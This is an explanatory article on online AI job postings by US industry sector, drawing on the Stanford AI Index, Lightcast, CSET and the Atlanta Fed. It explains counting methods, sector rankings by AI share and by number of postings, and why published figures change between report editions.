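# AI job postings by industry: which sectors seek the most AI workers, and how their shares changed during and after the pandemic

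## How AI job postings are counted and assigned to industries

An AI job posting is an online job advertisement in which an employer asks for at least one skill on a list of AI skills, such as machine learning or computer vision. The best-known count of these postings by industry appears in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Its data come from Lightcast, a labour-data firm formerly called Burning Glass and then Emsi Burning Glass, and each edition mostly covers the previous year. The US information sector, which includes software publishers and telephone companies, had the highest proportion of AI postings in every year from 2020 to 2025. In 2025, AI postings made up 13.2% of the sector's job postings, compared with 2.6% nationwide, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

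A job posting shows that an employer advertised a position, not that anyone filled it. Postings also don't count the people already doing AI work, who may have started years ago or never answered an advertisement. An industry can therefore advertise many AI jobs while few of its employees work on AI, or the reverse.

### From advertisement to AI posting

Lightcast collects job advertisements with programs called spiders, which copy them from job boards and company websites. Stanford HAI says its figures draw on over 51,000 sites. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, which describes collection across more than 165 countries, gives a total of over 220,000, including both historical and current sources. *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact* (O'Kane, 2024) reports that Lightcast collects more than 30 million US postings a year. O'Kane wrote as Lightcast's director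 of research, and most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from the firm.

Lightcast removes up to 80% of the advertisements its spiders find as duplicates, since employers place the same job on several sites. Each spider skips anything it has already collected from its own site. Lightcast then compares job title, company and location across sites, and treats matches within a 60-day window as one posting. An employer who placed the same advertisement every day for a year, on different sites, would be counted as having six postings. Lightcast also removes roughly another 1% a month as noise, such as pyramid schemes and spam.

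Burning Glass staff explained in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* that they count a posting only in the month they first find it. The series therefore measures new postings each month rather than all the jobs open at the time.

Lightcast's software scans the text of each posting for skills and finds 13 on average, according to an earlier version of the company's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. It recognises abbreviations and old names as well as standard terms, and it uses the surrounding words to determine, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Lightcast keeps the matches that pass an accuracy threshold. Every four weeks it runs its whole archive through the latest version of the software, so the count for a past year can keep changing.

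The firm's catalogue holds more than 33,000 skills. For the 2026 edition, its experts marked over 300 of them as AI skills and grouped these into ten clusters, which range from machine learning and generative AI to robotics and autonomous driving. A posting counts as an AI job if any of these skills appears anywhere in its text. A posting with several AI skills can fall into more than one cluster but counts only once in the total. The 2025 shares that Stanford HAI reports for the ten clusters therefore add up to about 4.1% of all US postings, although only 2.6% contain any AI skill.

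A posting needs only one skill from the list to count as an AI posting, and the list is broad. It includes obvious entries such as deep learning and PyTorch (a programming library for building neural networks), but also remote sensing, screen readers, thermal imaging analysis and servomotors. An advertisement for a technician who repairs servomotors, or for a web developer who checks pages with a screen reader, can therefore be counted without mentioning AI. This probably has little effect on the national figures, because the entire robotics cluster, which includes servomotors, appeared in only 0.08% of US postings in 2025, and the autonomous driving cluster, which includes remote sensing, in 0.14%. A handful of such advertisements could have a much larger effect on the figures for a small industry with few AI postings.

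The list also covers both people who build AI and people who use it, such as O'Kane's examples of a software engineer who builds a machine-learning model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT for copyediting. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the national series, warns that the definition is broad and that Lightcast revises the list every year.

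O'Kane also worries that employers will add AI terms because they are fashionable, not because the job needs them. To guard against this, Lightcast and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) divided AI skills into generic and specific ones in a study and required at least one specific skill. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead defines AI jobs by occupation. The AI Index requires only one skill from the list, and the figures here follow that rule unless otherwise stated.

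### The AI share of an industry

Some industries advertise far more than others, so a raw count of AI postings says little about how much of an industry's hiring involves AI. The AI Index's industry ranking uses a ratio, the AI share:

AI share (%) = 100 × AI postings in the industry ÷ all postings in the industry

The same ratio for a whole country is the national AI share. Suppose a country has only two industries, with these invented numbers:

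| | All postings | AI postings | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% |
| Retail | 20,000 | 340 | 1.7% |
| Whole country | 21,000 | 470 | 2.2% |

The national AI share is close to retail's because retailers account for nearly all postings. If retailers cut their postings to 10,000 in a bad year but still place the same 340 AI postings, retail's AI share doubles to 3.4% and the national share rises to 4.3%, even though no one has advertised for more AI workers. An AI share can change because the number of AI postings changes or because the total number of postings does. In a year when ordinary hiring collapses, the drop in total postings can cause most of the change.

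Changes in the AI share can also be given in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two are easy to confuse. The AI share of job postings in the information sector rose from 7.8% in 2024 to 13.2% in 2025, which is an increase of 5.4 percentage points, or 69%. The AI Index chart shows the relative change.

### Which employers belong to which industry

Lightcast classifies US employers using the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), the standard scheme in US government statistics. NAICS has 20 broad sectors with two-digit codes, divided into narrower industries with codes of up to six digits. The AI Index reports by sector, and some sectors combine dissimilar industries.

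The information sector's main parts include software publishing, traditional and internet publishing, film and sound recording, broadcasting and telecommunications, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information* page. The sector also covers data processing. A firm that writes software to order for clients falls instead under "professional, scientific, and technical services" (professional services for short), along with consultancies, research laboratories, law firms and engineering offices. What most people call the tech industry spans these two sectors, which had the two highest AI shares in 2025, at 13.2% for information and 6.5% for professional services.

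The agriculture sector, in full "agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting", covers more than farming. Microsoft's *NAICS Industry Codes V2* lists crops, livestock and aquaculture, forestry and logging, fishing, hunting and trapping, and support services for farms and forests. *Where Are the Artificial Intelligence Jobs?*, a Lightcast article (Hatton, 2022), described past AI work in the sector as mapping and predicting natural resources in forests and oceans. An employer might well ask for remote sensing skills for such work.

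Lightcast assigns each posting to a sector based on the employer's industry, not the type of job. It removes endings such as "Inc." from the company name, matches the name to an entry in its own company register, and copies that company's industry code onto the posting. Each company has only one code, for its main industry. A subsidiary whose name includes the parent's generally takes the parent's code, so "Walmart Canada" counts as Walmart. Staff assign the codes by examining company websites, with some help from AI tools and keyword rules. For example, a rule can directly assign the code for general hospitals to a company with "hospital" in its name.

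The Bureau of Labor Statistics assigns establishments, meaning individual places of business, to industries in its employment counts. NAICS groups establishments by their main activity, according to the South Dakota Department of Labor and Regulation. A large company can therefore appear in several sectors in the government's figures but in only one of Lightcast's. Sectors with the same name don't cover quite the same jobs in the two sources, so comparisons of AI postings with official employment numbers have to allow for that.

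When AI job postings are assigned by the employer's industry, they can count toward a different sector from the one that will use the technology. For example, the 2022 edition of NAICS classifies a maker of tractors and harvesters under manufacturing, with the code 333111, farm machinery and equipment manufacturing (World Of Taxonomy, *333111 Farm Machinery and Equipment Manufacturing*). If such a company advertises for engineers to build a self-driving tractor, the postings raise the AI share of manufacturing and leave agriculture's share unchanged.

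Postings from staffing agencies are harder to assign to an industry. Temporary help firms have the code 561320, in the sector for administrative support and waste management. The code correctly describes the employer, since temporary workers are legally employees of the agency, not the client, according to World Of Taxonomy's *Temporary Help Services*. But when an agency advertises under its own name for a data scientist to work at a bank, the posting counts as administrative support even though the demand comes from finance. Lightcast flags staffing companies so that users can exclude them, but Stanford HAI's description of the data does not mention whether the AI Index does so. In 2025 the administrative support sector had an AI share of 0.46%, the lowest of the 15 sectors in the AI Index chart, so any AI postings from agencies in those figures are far outnumbered by other postings.

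The one-code rule matters most for Amazon, which Lightcast classifies under 459999, "all other miscellaneous retailers". Lightcast acknowledges in its *Company & Industry Classification Methodology* that many Amazon establishments may work in other industries. Under the rule, an Amazon advertisement for a machine-learning engineer counts as retail, just as one for a warehouse worker does. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing arm, carries the parent's name, so its postings would normally count as retail too, although hosting and processing data is information-sector work. The rule must therefore raise retail's AI share and lower the information sector's count of AI postings. Lightcast does not publish the size of the effect, but retail's AI share was only 1.7% in 2025, so one very large employer of engineers could account for a noticeable part of it.

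### What the advertisements leave out

Some jobs never appear online, such as those that small businesses advertise with a "Help Wanted" sign in the window and those filled through union hiring halls. To estimate how much it misses, Lightcast compares its totals with the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures job openings across the economy. JOLTS includes an opening in every month it stays open, while the postings data include it only once. Burning Glass therefore scaled up its figures using the ratio of new to active advertisements in another online series. The adjusted total was roughly 85% of JOLTS openings for 2016. In the 2026 edition, Lightcast puts its coverage at over 99% of total labour demand.

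That last number should be treated with some caution because it is the firm's own estimate and is based on comparing totals. Surplus postings in one industry can offset missing ones in another, so a total can look nearly complete even when the mix of industries is skewed.

O'Kane notes that information technology employers are very likely to advertise online, while retailers are less likely to because they can rely on signs and other in-person advertising. This raises the measured national AI share, because the industries that most want AI skills are also the best covered. It probably inflates the AI share of the poorly covered industries as well. If the retailers in the example above also filled 5,000 shop-floor jobs through window signs, their true AI share would be 340 out of 25,000, or about 1.4%, not 1.7%. Neither distortion looks large enough to erase a gap as wide as the one between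 information and retail, but they matter more for sectors whose shares are within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. The data may also understate demand for AI users in every industry, because O'Kane suspects that jobs that only use AI tools are advertised online less often than jobs that develop them.

Even a complete set of advertisements would not give the number of vacancies, because one advertisement may cover several openings. Lightcast records the number of openings separately where it can. Removing duplicates can also lead to an undercount, since a company that places ten separate advertisements for the same job title in the same city within 60 days may register as a single posting. The undercount is largest where employers recruit in bulk for identical roles, whether in warehouses, call centres or software. Advertisements that stay up too long have the opposite effect,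 because a fresh copy after 60 days counts as a new posting.

An employer may advertise a job and hire nobody. Lightcast describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing" and warns that their link with vacancies is imperfect. Its web crawlers revisit each advertisement and mark it as expired once the page is gone or the site lists the job as inactive, but this doesn't show whether the employer hired someone, gave up, or never seriously meant to hire.

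## Two rankings of industries: AI share and number of AI postings

The US sectors with the highest AI shares in 2025 were information (13.2%), professional services (6.5%), finance and insurance (5.3%), and manufacturing (4.7%). The table lists all 15 sectors in Stanford HAI's chart. The last column divides each sector's AI share by the national share of 2.56%, so a figure above 1 means employers in that sector ask for AI skills more often than US employers in general.

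| Sector | AI share, 2025 | Multiple of national AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 13.22% | 5.2 |
| Professional, scientific, and technical services | 6.49% | 2.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 5.33% | 2.1 |
| Manufacturing | 4.66% | 1.8 |
| Management of companies and enterprises | 3.28% | 1.3 |
| Utilities | 2.89% | 1.1 |
| Educational services | 2.42% | 0.9 |
| Real estate and rental and leasing | 2.08% | 0.8 |
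| Wholesale trade | 1.93% | 0.8 |
| Mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction | 1.87% | 0.7 |
| Public administration | 1.69% | 0.7 |
| Retail trade | 1.67% | 0.7 |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 1.32% | 0.5 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 1.26% | 0.5 |
| Administrative support and waste management | 0.46% | 0.2 |

Only six sectors exceed the national AI share. Below them, the eight sectors from educational services to transportation lie within 1.2 percentage points of each other. Public administration and retail are 0.02 points apart, so a small change in coverage or in the skills list could swap their ranks. Agriculture, which briefly ranked third in 2020, is thirteenth.

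Sector averages can make demand for AI skills look more widespread than it is. In 2024, 12 of these 15 sectors had an AI share of at least 1%. The Atlanta Fed's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) divides the same firm's postings into more detailed industries, and only 29% of those industries reached 1% that year. Some of the gap arises because the paper used a list of 173 AI skills, while the AI Index used more than 300. The rest probably comes from a minority of industries that raise their sectors' averages.

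A sector's AI postings can be concentrated in one industry. The University of Maryland's *Diffusion of AI Jobs Across Sectors* (2025) reports that makers of computers and electronic products placed 15% of manufacturing's postings but 46% of its AI postings. These companies therefore asked for AI skills almost five times as often as other manufacturers. In the information sector, software publishers placed 43% of all postings and 62% of AI postings, so their AI share was roughly twice that of the sector's other employers, such as broadcasters and telephone companies. The university's researchers track AI postings with LinkUp, a job-data firm that collects advertisements from employers' own career pages.

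### The sectors missing from the chart

The AI Index chart for 2020 covers 19 of the 20 NAICS sectors. Later charts leave out health care, construction, and accommodation and food services. The 2025 chart also leaves out arts and entertainment, as well as "other services", a mixed group that includes repair shops and hairdressers.

Some of the missing sectors are among those that post the most jobs in the country. In the University of Maryland data, health care and social assistance together with accommodation and food services accounted for 28% of all US job postings but only 1.5% of AI postings. In each of the two sectors, AI jobs made up 0.05% of postings or less. Health industries are also the largest group in PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), with 20.3% of US postings. The consulting firm uses Lightcast data and its own industry groups instead of NAICS sectors.

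Without these sectors, the chart makes demand across the economy look higher than it is. The simple average of its 15 AI shares is 3.4%, well above the national 2.56%, partly because a simple average gives small sectors as much weight as large ones and partly because the chart omits hospitals and restaurants. Administrative support has the lowest AI share on the chart but may not have the lowest in the economy. Stanford HAI writes that demand for AI talent rose in all economic sectors in 2025, but its chart covers only 15 of them.

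The Maryland researchers attribute the low AI shares in health care and hospitality to complex physical work that AI and robots can't yet do. This explanation fits restaurants better than hospitals, which also employ many people to read scans, process bills and analyse data. Hospitals also advertise for so many nurses and carers that even many openings for data scientists would barely raise their AI share.

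### Why a high AI share need not mean many AI jobs

A simple formula links the AI share of a sector to the number of AI jobs its employers advertise. Let w_i be sector i's share of all job postings in the country and s_i its AI share. The national AI share, S, is the average of the sectors' AI shares, weighted by how much each sector advertises:

S = Σ (w_i × s_i)

Each product w_i × s_i is the part of the national AI share that comes from one sector. Dividing it by the total gives the sector's share of all AI postings:

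Share of all AI postings = w_i × s_i ÷ S

A sector's share of all AI postings therefore equals its share of all postings multiplied by s_i ÷ S, the multiple in the last column of the table above. The information sector's share of AI postings was 5.2 times its share of all postings, but a sector with a high multiple can still have a small share of AI postings if it has few postings overall.

Stanford HAI gives both measures for US states, and the two rankings differ. Washington, D.C., had the highest AI share in 2025, at 6.2%, but only 1.4% of the country's AI postings. California had a lower AI share, at 4.3%, but 17.2% of the country's AI postings. This is because California had many more job postings overall, about 10% of the US total according to the formula, compared with about 0.6% for Washington.

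The sector chart gives AI shares without posting totals, so it isn't enough to rank industries by their number of AI postings. The Maryland figures for the fourth quarter of 2024 go further. They put the AI share of professional services at 2.40%, the national AI share at 0.72%, and the sector's share of all AI postings at 24.0%. The formula then gives the missing weight:

w = 24.0% × 0.72 ÷ 2.40 = 7.2%

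Professional services firms thus placed about one in 14 US job postings but almost one in four AI postings. The researchers also group professional services, information, manufacturing, finance and insurance, and retail as the "Big 5" sectors. Together these had 89% of AI postings and about 47% of all postings, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Jobs Jump Amid IT Job Slump* (2025). The rest of this table comes from subtraction and the same formula, and its figures are approximate.

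| Sectors | Share of all postings (w) | AI share (s) | Share of all AI postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 7.2% | 2.40% | 24.0% |
| Information, manufacturing, finance and retail | 40% | 1.2% | 65% |
| Health care, accommodation and food services | 28% | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| All other sectors | 25% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Whole economy | 100% | 0.72% | 100% |

Retail is the clearest example of the two rankings differing. Its AI share is below the national figure, but it is one of the five sectors with nearly all the AI postings because retailers advertise so many jobs. A few companies may also account for much of its AI hiring. Amazon's retail business had about 23 AI postings for every 100 information technology jobs it advertised, and Walmart had about 18, while other retailers had 9.

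The information sector had the highest AI share in the Maryland data too, at 3.24%. Information employers would have needed to place 5.3% of all US postings to match the number of AI postings in professional services. The published figures are not enough to tell whether they did.

PwC puts technology, media and telecoms, the group closest to the information sector, at 3.1% of US postings. If the information sector had the same share, it accounted for about 16% of AI postings in 2025 (3.1% × 13.22 ÷ 2.56), or around 160,000 of the roughly 995,000 nationwide. The national total is calculated from California's 170,881 AI postings and its 17.2% share. If professional services firms still placed 7.2% of all postings, they had about 18% of the AI postings. These rough estimates mix sources and are too close to rank the two sectors, but they make it very unlikely that most AI postings came from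 the information sector, which would have needed nearly 10% of all US postings to reach half.

Professional services had 13.5% of AI postings in the first quarter of 2018, so its share rose by more than ten percentage points in under seven years. Anil Gupta, the Maryland professor who co-leads the project, thinks companies in less digitised sectors have handed much of their AI work to consulting firms such as Accenture and Deloitte. If so, those companies' own postings understate how much AI labour they use. The explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with these figures, which group postings by the employer's industry and not by its clients' industries. Consulting firms might also have added AI skills to advertisements for staff they would have hired anyway.

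### CSET's count by occupation

*AI and Industry* (Phinisee, Toney and Flagg, 2021), a study from the Georgetown research centre CSET, appears to contradict the information sector's lead. It found 9.1 million AI-related postings in professional services and 5.8 million in manufacturing between 2010 and 2019. It gives the information sector's total only by comparison, reporting that manufacturing had 150% more postings and professional services 296% more. Both figures imply about 2.3 million postings in the information sector.

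The authors examined whether news coverage of AI matched what employers were looking for. From the 20 NAICS sectors, they chose five in which they expected meaningful uses of AI: information, manufacturing, professional services, real estate, and transportation and warehousing. They then counted articles from 2011 to 2019 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" alongside any company with at least 0.5% of its sector's postings. Companies in the information sector, which in this study includes Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, dominated the coverage. The authors concluded that attention to the technology giants could distract policymakers from the sectors advertising most of the relevant jobs.

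Their job data came from Burning Glass, as Lightcast was then called, but they didn't look for AI skills in the text. They counted a posting as AI-related if its occupation belonged to one of four groups:

- **Technical Team 1:** occupations whose members work on AI, could do so, or could move sideways into AI development.
- **Technical Team 2:** occupations with the skills for a technical role on an AI team, perhaps after some minimal extra training.
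- **Product Team:** occupations that complement the technical ones, such as project managers and legal compliance officers.
- **Commercial Team:** occupations that support the marketing, scaling or purchase of AI.

Technical Team 1 was by far the largest group in information and professional services. The second-largest group was Technical Team 2 in manufacturing and the product team in the other sectors. Real estate and transportation had a more even mix. The same differences appeared at the largest job advertiser in each sector. The defence manufacturer Northrop Grumman mostly sought workers for the two technical teams, while demand for product jobs was very high at the property firm CBRE and at FedEx.

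Phinisee and colleagues also compared AI-related postings with all postings over time. AI-related postings grew in every sector, but never faster than the sector's postings as a whole. The researchers had not expected this, and inferred that companies were not trying to expand their AI talent faster than the rest of their workforce. They warned policymakers against training more AI workers than industry would want.

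### Which definition to trust

CSET's occupation-based definition explains both the large totals and the lack of faster growth. It counts a compliance officer's job as AI-related even if the advertisement never mentions AI. By this definition, professional services alone averaged 910,000 AI-related postings a year, nearly three times the 325,724 that the AI Index's skill-based count found in the entire US in 2019.

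Counting AI postings by skill and by occupation can give different growth rates. Suppose a company advertised for 100 web developers in 2010 and asked for an AI skill in two of those postings. In 2019 it advertised for 150 and asked for an AI skill in 15, while its total postings for all jobs also grew by half. A skill-based count would rise from 2 to 15, but an occupation-based count would rise from 100 to 150, the same rate as the company's total postings. CSET's occupation-based method can therefore detect a shift towards technical and managerial occupations, but not a growing demand for AI skills within them.

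Skill-based counts did find growing demand for AI workers. The Atlanta Fed found that the national AI share rose more than fivefold over the decade CSET studied, from 0.16% in 2010 to 0.84% in 2019. Both findings can be correct, because the Atlanta Fed measured demand for AI skills, while CSET looked at occupations that might use them. CSET's conclusion about demand for AI talent goes further than an occupation count can support, and CSET acknowledges that it doesn't measure AI jobs directly.

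The ranking of sectors also needs care. Manufacturing's 5.8 million postings include jobs for engineers, and manufacturers asked for general engineering degrees more than any other in 2019. Many of those jobs probably had little to do with AI. The study also left out finance and insurance, which ranks third by AI share in both the AI Index and the Maryland data, so its ranking can't show which sectors lead the whole economy. Its finding that professional services had more relevant jobs than information is more reliable, because a ranking by number can easily differ from one by AI share.

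Counting by occupation is useful because the count doesn't change when AI terms become fashionable in job advertisements. It also includes jobs on AI teams whose postings list no AI skill, such as, perhaps, a project manager for a speech-recognition product, and indicates roughly how many technical workers a sector could move to AI work. But a fixed list of occupations will miss AI work that spreads to other occupations. By 2024, almost a quarter of all occupations had an AI share of at least 1%, according to the Atlanta Fed, and demand was growing for proofreaders, technical writers and economists with AI skills.

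Skill-based counts also have errors. When it launched its map of AI jobs, the University of Maryland (2024) claimed that up to 70% of the jobs identified by keyword-based methods in earlier research were false positives. The university was promoting its own alternative, and "up to" describes the worst case. The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) puts the national AI share at 1.13% in 2025, less than half of the AI Index figure, which uses Lightcast data. The two sources differ less in how they rank the leading sectors, and information, professional services and finance take the first three places in both. A skill-based definition is better for identifying which industries want AI workers, because it at least requires the employer to have asked for AI skills.

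### Academic findings from before 2022

Economists who used Burning Glass data for the 2010s found much the same leaders by AI share. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market*, by Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, found that demand for AI skills from 2010 to 2019 was highest in information, professional services and finance. Among occupations, demand was highest in information technology, followed by architecture and engineering, the sciences, and management. Companies with higher stock-market values, more cash and more research spending also asked for AI skills more often. The OECD working paper *Demand for AI skills in jobs* found that the same three sectors were the most AI-intensive in every country it covered.

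In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied vacancies from 2010 to October 2018 using two skill-based definitions of AI jobs. The narrow one counted vacancies that required at least one of 33 skills, such as machine learning, image recognition or the programming tool Keras. The broad one covered whole groups of skills, including data science. The researchers preferred the narrow definition because they feared the broad one would include ordinary information technology work. By the narrow measure, the share of vacancies requiring AI skills rose rapidly after 2015. It rose in every industry, most strongly in information, professional and business services, finance, and manufacturing. These are also the top four sectors by AI share in the AI Index for 2025, though their order can vary.

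For their main analysis, however, Acemoglu and colleagues dropped the two sectors that now top the ranking. They wanted to study companies that use AI in their own work, whereas information companies often sell AI products and consultancies help clients adopt them. A high AI share in those two sectors therefore partly reflects demand from elsewhere in the economy.

Among the remaining sectors, researchers tested whether AI hiring grew most where AI could already do some of the work. They treated a company's vacancies in one local labour market as an establishment, and scored each establishment's exposure to AI by the occupations it had advertised in 2010–2012. For their main index, they rated occupations by how relevant AI progress, in areas such as image recognition, was to the abilities required. Differences in exposure about as large as the gap between finance and mining were associated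 with roughly 16% more growth in AI vacancies by 2016–2018.

Industry explained only part of this. The estimate was about 14% after adjusting for company size and location, and it fell to 9% after also comparing establishments within the same detailed industry. So even within an industry, employers whose staff did more work that AI could handle were increasing their AI hiring faster. But the result depends on the measure of exposure. A second index gave a weaker association, and a third gave a slightly negative one within industries.

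In more recent data, PwC classifies AI postings as developer roles if they require advanced AI skills, and as user roles if they require only AI literacy or the ability to apply AI. In 2025, manufacturing had the highest proportion of developer roles among PwC's eight US sector groups, at 14.3% of its AI postings. In government and the public sector, 94.6% of AI postings were for user roles. Most AI postings were therefore for people who would apply the technology in their work, even in the industries with the highest AI shares.

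## Why figures for the same year differ between reports

Stanford HAI's figure for the AI share of information-sector job postings in 2021 rose from 3.30% in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) to 4.85% in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). The figure for 2024 fell from 9.33% in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025) to 7.82% in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition.

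Lightcast keeps reprocessing its archive with new skills lists, sources and software, so each edition draws on slightly different data. Comparing one year from one edition with the next year from another can therefore show false growth or hide real growth.

### How large the revisions are

The table compares the published AI shares of five sectors. The changes are relative, not in percentage points.

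| Sector | 2021, in 2022 edition | 2021, in 2023 edition | Change | 2024, in 2025 edition | 2024, in 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 3.30% | 4.85% | +47% | 9.33% | 7.82% | −16% |
| Professional services | 2.59% | 3.86% | +49% | 5.25% | 4.41% | −16% |
| Finance and insurance | 1.81% | 2.94% | +62% | 3.76% | 3.27% | −13% |
| Manufacturing | 2.02% | 2.86% | +42% | 3.75% | 3.35% | −11% |
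| Agriculture | 0.95% | 1.66% | +75% | 1.07% | 0.99% | −7% |

The revisions changed the ranking of sectors because they altered some sectors' AI shares far more than others. For 2021, they raised the share in public administration from 0.95% to 0.98% but doubled the share in administrative support from 0.28% to 0.56%. They lowered the 2024 share by 1% in transportation and by 27% in administrative support.

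Information and professional services held the top two places throughout, but third place depends on the edition. For 2021, manufacturing was third in the 2022 edition and finance was third in the 2023 edition. For 2024, finance was third by 0.01 points in the 2025 edition, but manufacturing was third in the 2026 edition.

If a reader takes each year's figure from the edition that first reported it, the information sector's AI share appears to rise 61% from 2021 to 2022, from 3.30% to 5.30%. The 2023 edition, which covers both years, shows a rise of 9%, from 4.85% to 5.30%. The same mistake makes a slight fall in agriculture's share look like a 73% rise. For 2024 to 2025, it understates growth in the information sector's share, which appears to rise 42%, from 9.33% to 13.22%, while the 2026 edition shows a rise of 69%.

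The national figures have the same problem. The US share was 0.90% for 2021 in the 2022 edition and 2.05% for 2022 in the 2023 edition, so it seems to have more than doubled in a year. In the Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees* (2025), which uses Lightcast data to build one series for 2010 to 2024, the share rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 1.6% in 2022.

Comparing figures from different editions also exaggerates the decline from 2022 to 2023. Kariuki's national figure for 2023 is 1.4%, almost a third below the 2.05% published earlier for 2022. Lightcast's *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?* takes both years from the 2024 edition and gives a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, or one fifth. The Atlanta Fed series also fell by about a fifth.

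### What changed between editions

The large increase in the 2021 figures came with a change of method. According to a footnote in the 2023 edition, Lightcast had "slightly changed" how it identified AI postings in 2022, and some numbers would not fully match the previous edition's. The change raised most sectors' AI shares by more than 40%, which is more than "slightly" suggests. The footnote does not describe the new method.

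Coverage also grew, from over 45,000 websites in the 2022 edition to over 51,000 in the 2023 edition. The added websites would raise the AI share only if AI jobs made up a higher proportion of their postings than of those on the existing sites. A change in how Lightcast recognised AI skills therefore seems more likely to have caused most of the increase.

The skills list has also grown, from fewer than 90 AI skills in the appendix to the 2022 edition to over 300 in the 2026 edition. The 2023 edition grouped the skills into seven clusters. By the 2025 edition there were two more, for generative AI and for AI ethics and governance, and the 2026 edition added a tenth for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

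Some skills in the AI agent cluster appeared under other headings in earlier editions. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were among the generative AI skills in the 2025 edition and moved to the agent cluster a year later. "Chatbot" was listed under natural language processing in the 2022 edition. The agent cluster appeared in 0.23% of US postings in 2025, but it must have added less than that to the national AI share, because many of these postings would have counted as AI postings without it.

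Adding a new skill such as ChatGPT to the list raises the AI share in recent years but leaves earlier years like 2015 almost unchanged, because employers were not asking for it then. A broader list can also raise the starting point of a series. The Atlanta Fed's 2024 paper shows a fivefold increase from 2010 to 2019, starting from 0.16%. *By Degrees*, published a year later, shows a threefold increase, from 0.5% to 1.5%. Both papers use Lightcast data, so a different choice of skills is the most likely reason for the difference.

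The 2024 figures fell in the 2026 edition. New skills can't explain the drop, because adding a skill to the list can only increase the number of AI postings. A footnote in that edition attributes differences from earlier versions to "data updates and revisions" and says that year-over-year trends remain consistent. It links to a page where Lightcast describes changes to its global data, including 30% more postings for Belgium in 2024 and 15% more for Germany. The page's country table does not include the United States, and the new skills software it describes covers German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch.

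Lightcast made a separate update to its US data on January 16, 2026, about three months before the 2026 edition came out. The firm added postings that name no particular state and improved how it assigns postings to cities. It expected these changes to raise each month's US total by about 5% from January 2023 onwards (Lightcast, 2026).

Extra postings without AI skills would lower AI shares, but 5% is too few to account for the whole revision. If the information sector had gained 5% more postings in 2024, none of them listing AI skills, its AI share would have fallen from 9.33% to 8.89%. A fall to 7.82% would have required 19% more such postings. Either the additions were concentrated in a few sectors, or Lightcast also removed or reclassified some AI postings. The number of 2024 postings that listed generative AI by name fell only slightly, from 66,635 to 65,557. This is some evidence that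 Lightcast did not broadly remove AI postings, but it covers only one skill, and the cause of the rest of the revision remains unclear.

Most of Lightcast's maintenance has much smaller effects. In November 2023, Lightcast improved its recognition of company names, which helps it find duplicate advertisements. It estimated that this changed US posting totals by no more than 1.2% in any year from 2018 to 2023. If the number of AI postings stayed the same, a 1.2% change in the total would move an AI share of 5% by only about 0.06 percentage points.

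The next edition may revise the figures again. According to Lightcast's *Analyst Platform Changelog*, an update in October 2026 merged over 1,000 overlapping skills and created a new category for AI and machine learning. A merger could change the count of AI postings if it combined a skill on the AI list with one that was not, although Lightcast says the mergers lose no information.

### How to compare years

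The simplest way to compare two years is to take both figures from the same edition, because Lightcast uses the same skills list and method for both. The 2023 edition gives sector figures for 2021 and 2022, the 2025 edition for 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 edition for 2024 and 2025.

Comparing years within a single edition removes most of the problem, but an edition can still contain smaller breaks. The postings that Lightcast added in January 2026 start in January 2023, so a national series that includes them has a slightly broader base from that month. Lightcast's *Lighcast Postings (US)* describes another increase in coverage from June 2025, when the firm restored one job board, added several specialist and state boards, and collected more postings from employers' own application systems. The 2025 figures therefore have somewhat wider coverage than those for 2024. This is unlikely to explain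 much of a 69% rise in the information sector, but it could matter for a sector whose AI share moved by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

When no edition contains both years, two editions can be linked through a year that they share. The older figure is multiplied by the ratio of the new value to the old value in the shared year:

Linked figure = old figure × (new value in shared year ÷ old value in shared year)

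The information sector from 2020 to 2022 is a useful example. The 2021 edition put its AI share for 2020 at 2.8%, and the 2023 edition put it at 5.30% for 2022. Side by side, these figures show an increase of 89%. The 2022 and 2023 editions both report 2021, so the ratio between them can bring the 2020 figure into line with the newer method:

2.8% × (4.85 ÷ 3.30) = 2.8% × 1.47 = 4.1%

The increase from 2020 to 2022 is then from about 4.1% to 5.3%, or 29%. Most of the apparent growth came from the revision.

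The linked figure is an estimate, and rounding is its smallest source of error. A published 2.8% could be anything from 2.75% to 2.85% before rounding, which puts the increase between 26% and 31%. The calculation also assumes that the new method would have raised the 2020 figure by the same factor as the 2021 figure. If the true factor for 2020 were 10% higher, the increase would be 17%, and if it were 10% lower, the increase would be 43%.

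The calculation also has to assume that the 2021 and 2022 editions used the same method, because their sector charts have no year in common. If the methods differed, the 4.1% is wrong by an unknown amount. The example supports a moderate increase in the information sector's AI share, but not a precise rate.

Each sector also needs its own factor. Applying agriculture's factor of 1.75 to the information sector would give a 2020 share of 4.9% and reduce the increase to 8%. Longer chains are even less reliable, because each link adds another factor with its own error.

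### The mistaken national share of 1.7% and 1.9%

One pair of figures from the 2023 edition is often misread. According to the chapter's highlights, AI postings increased "on average from 1.7% in 2021 to 1.9% in 2022" across the sectors with data. Lightcast presented these sector averages as the AI share of the overall job market in its article on the edition, but it gave the national AI share for 2022 as 2.05% in the same article.

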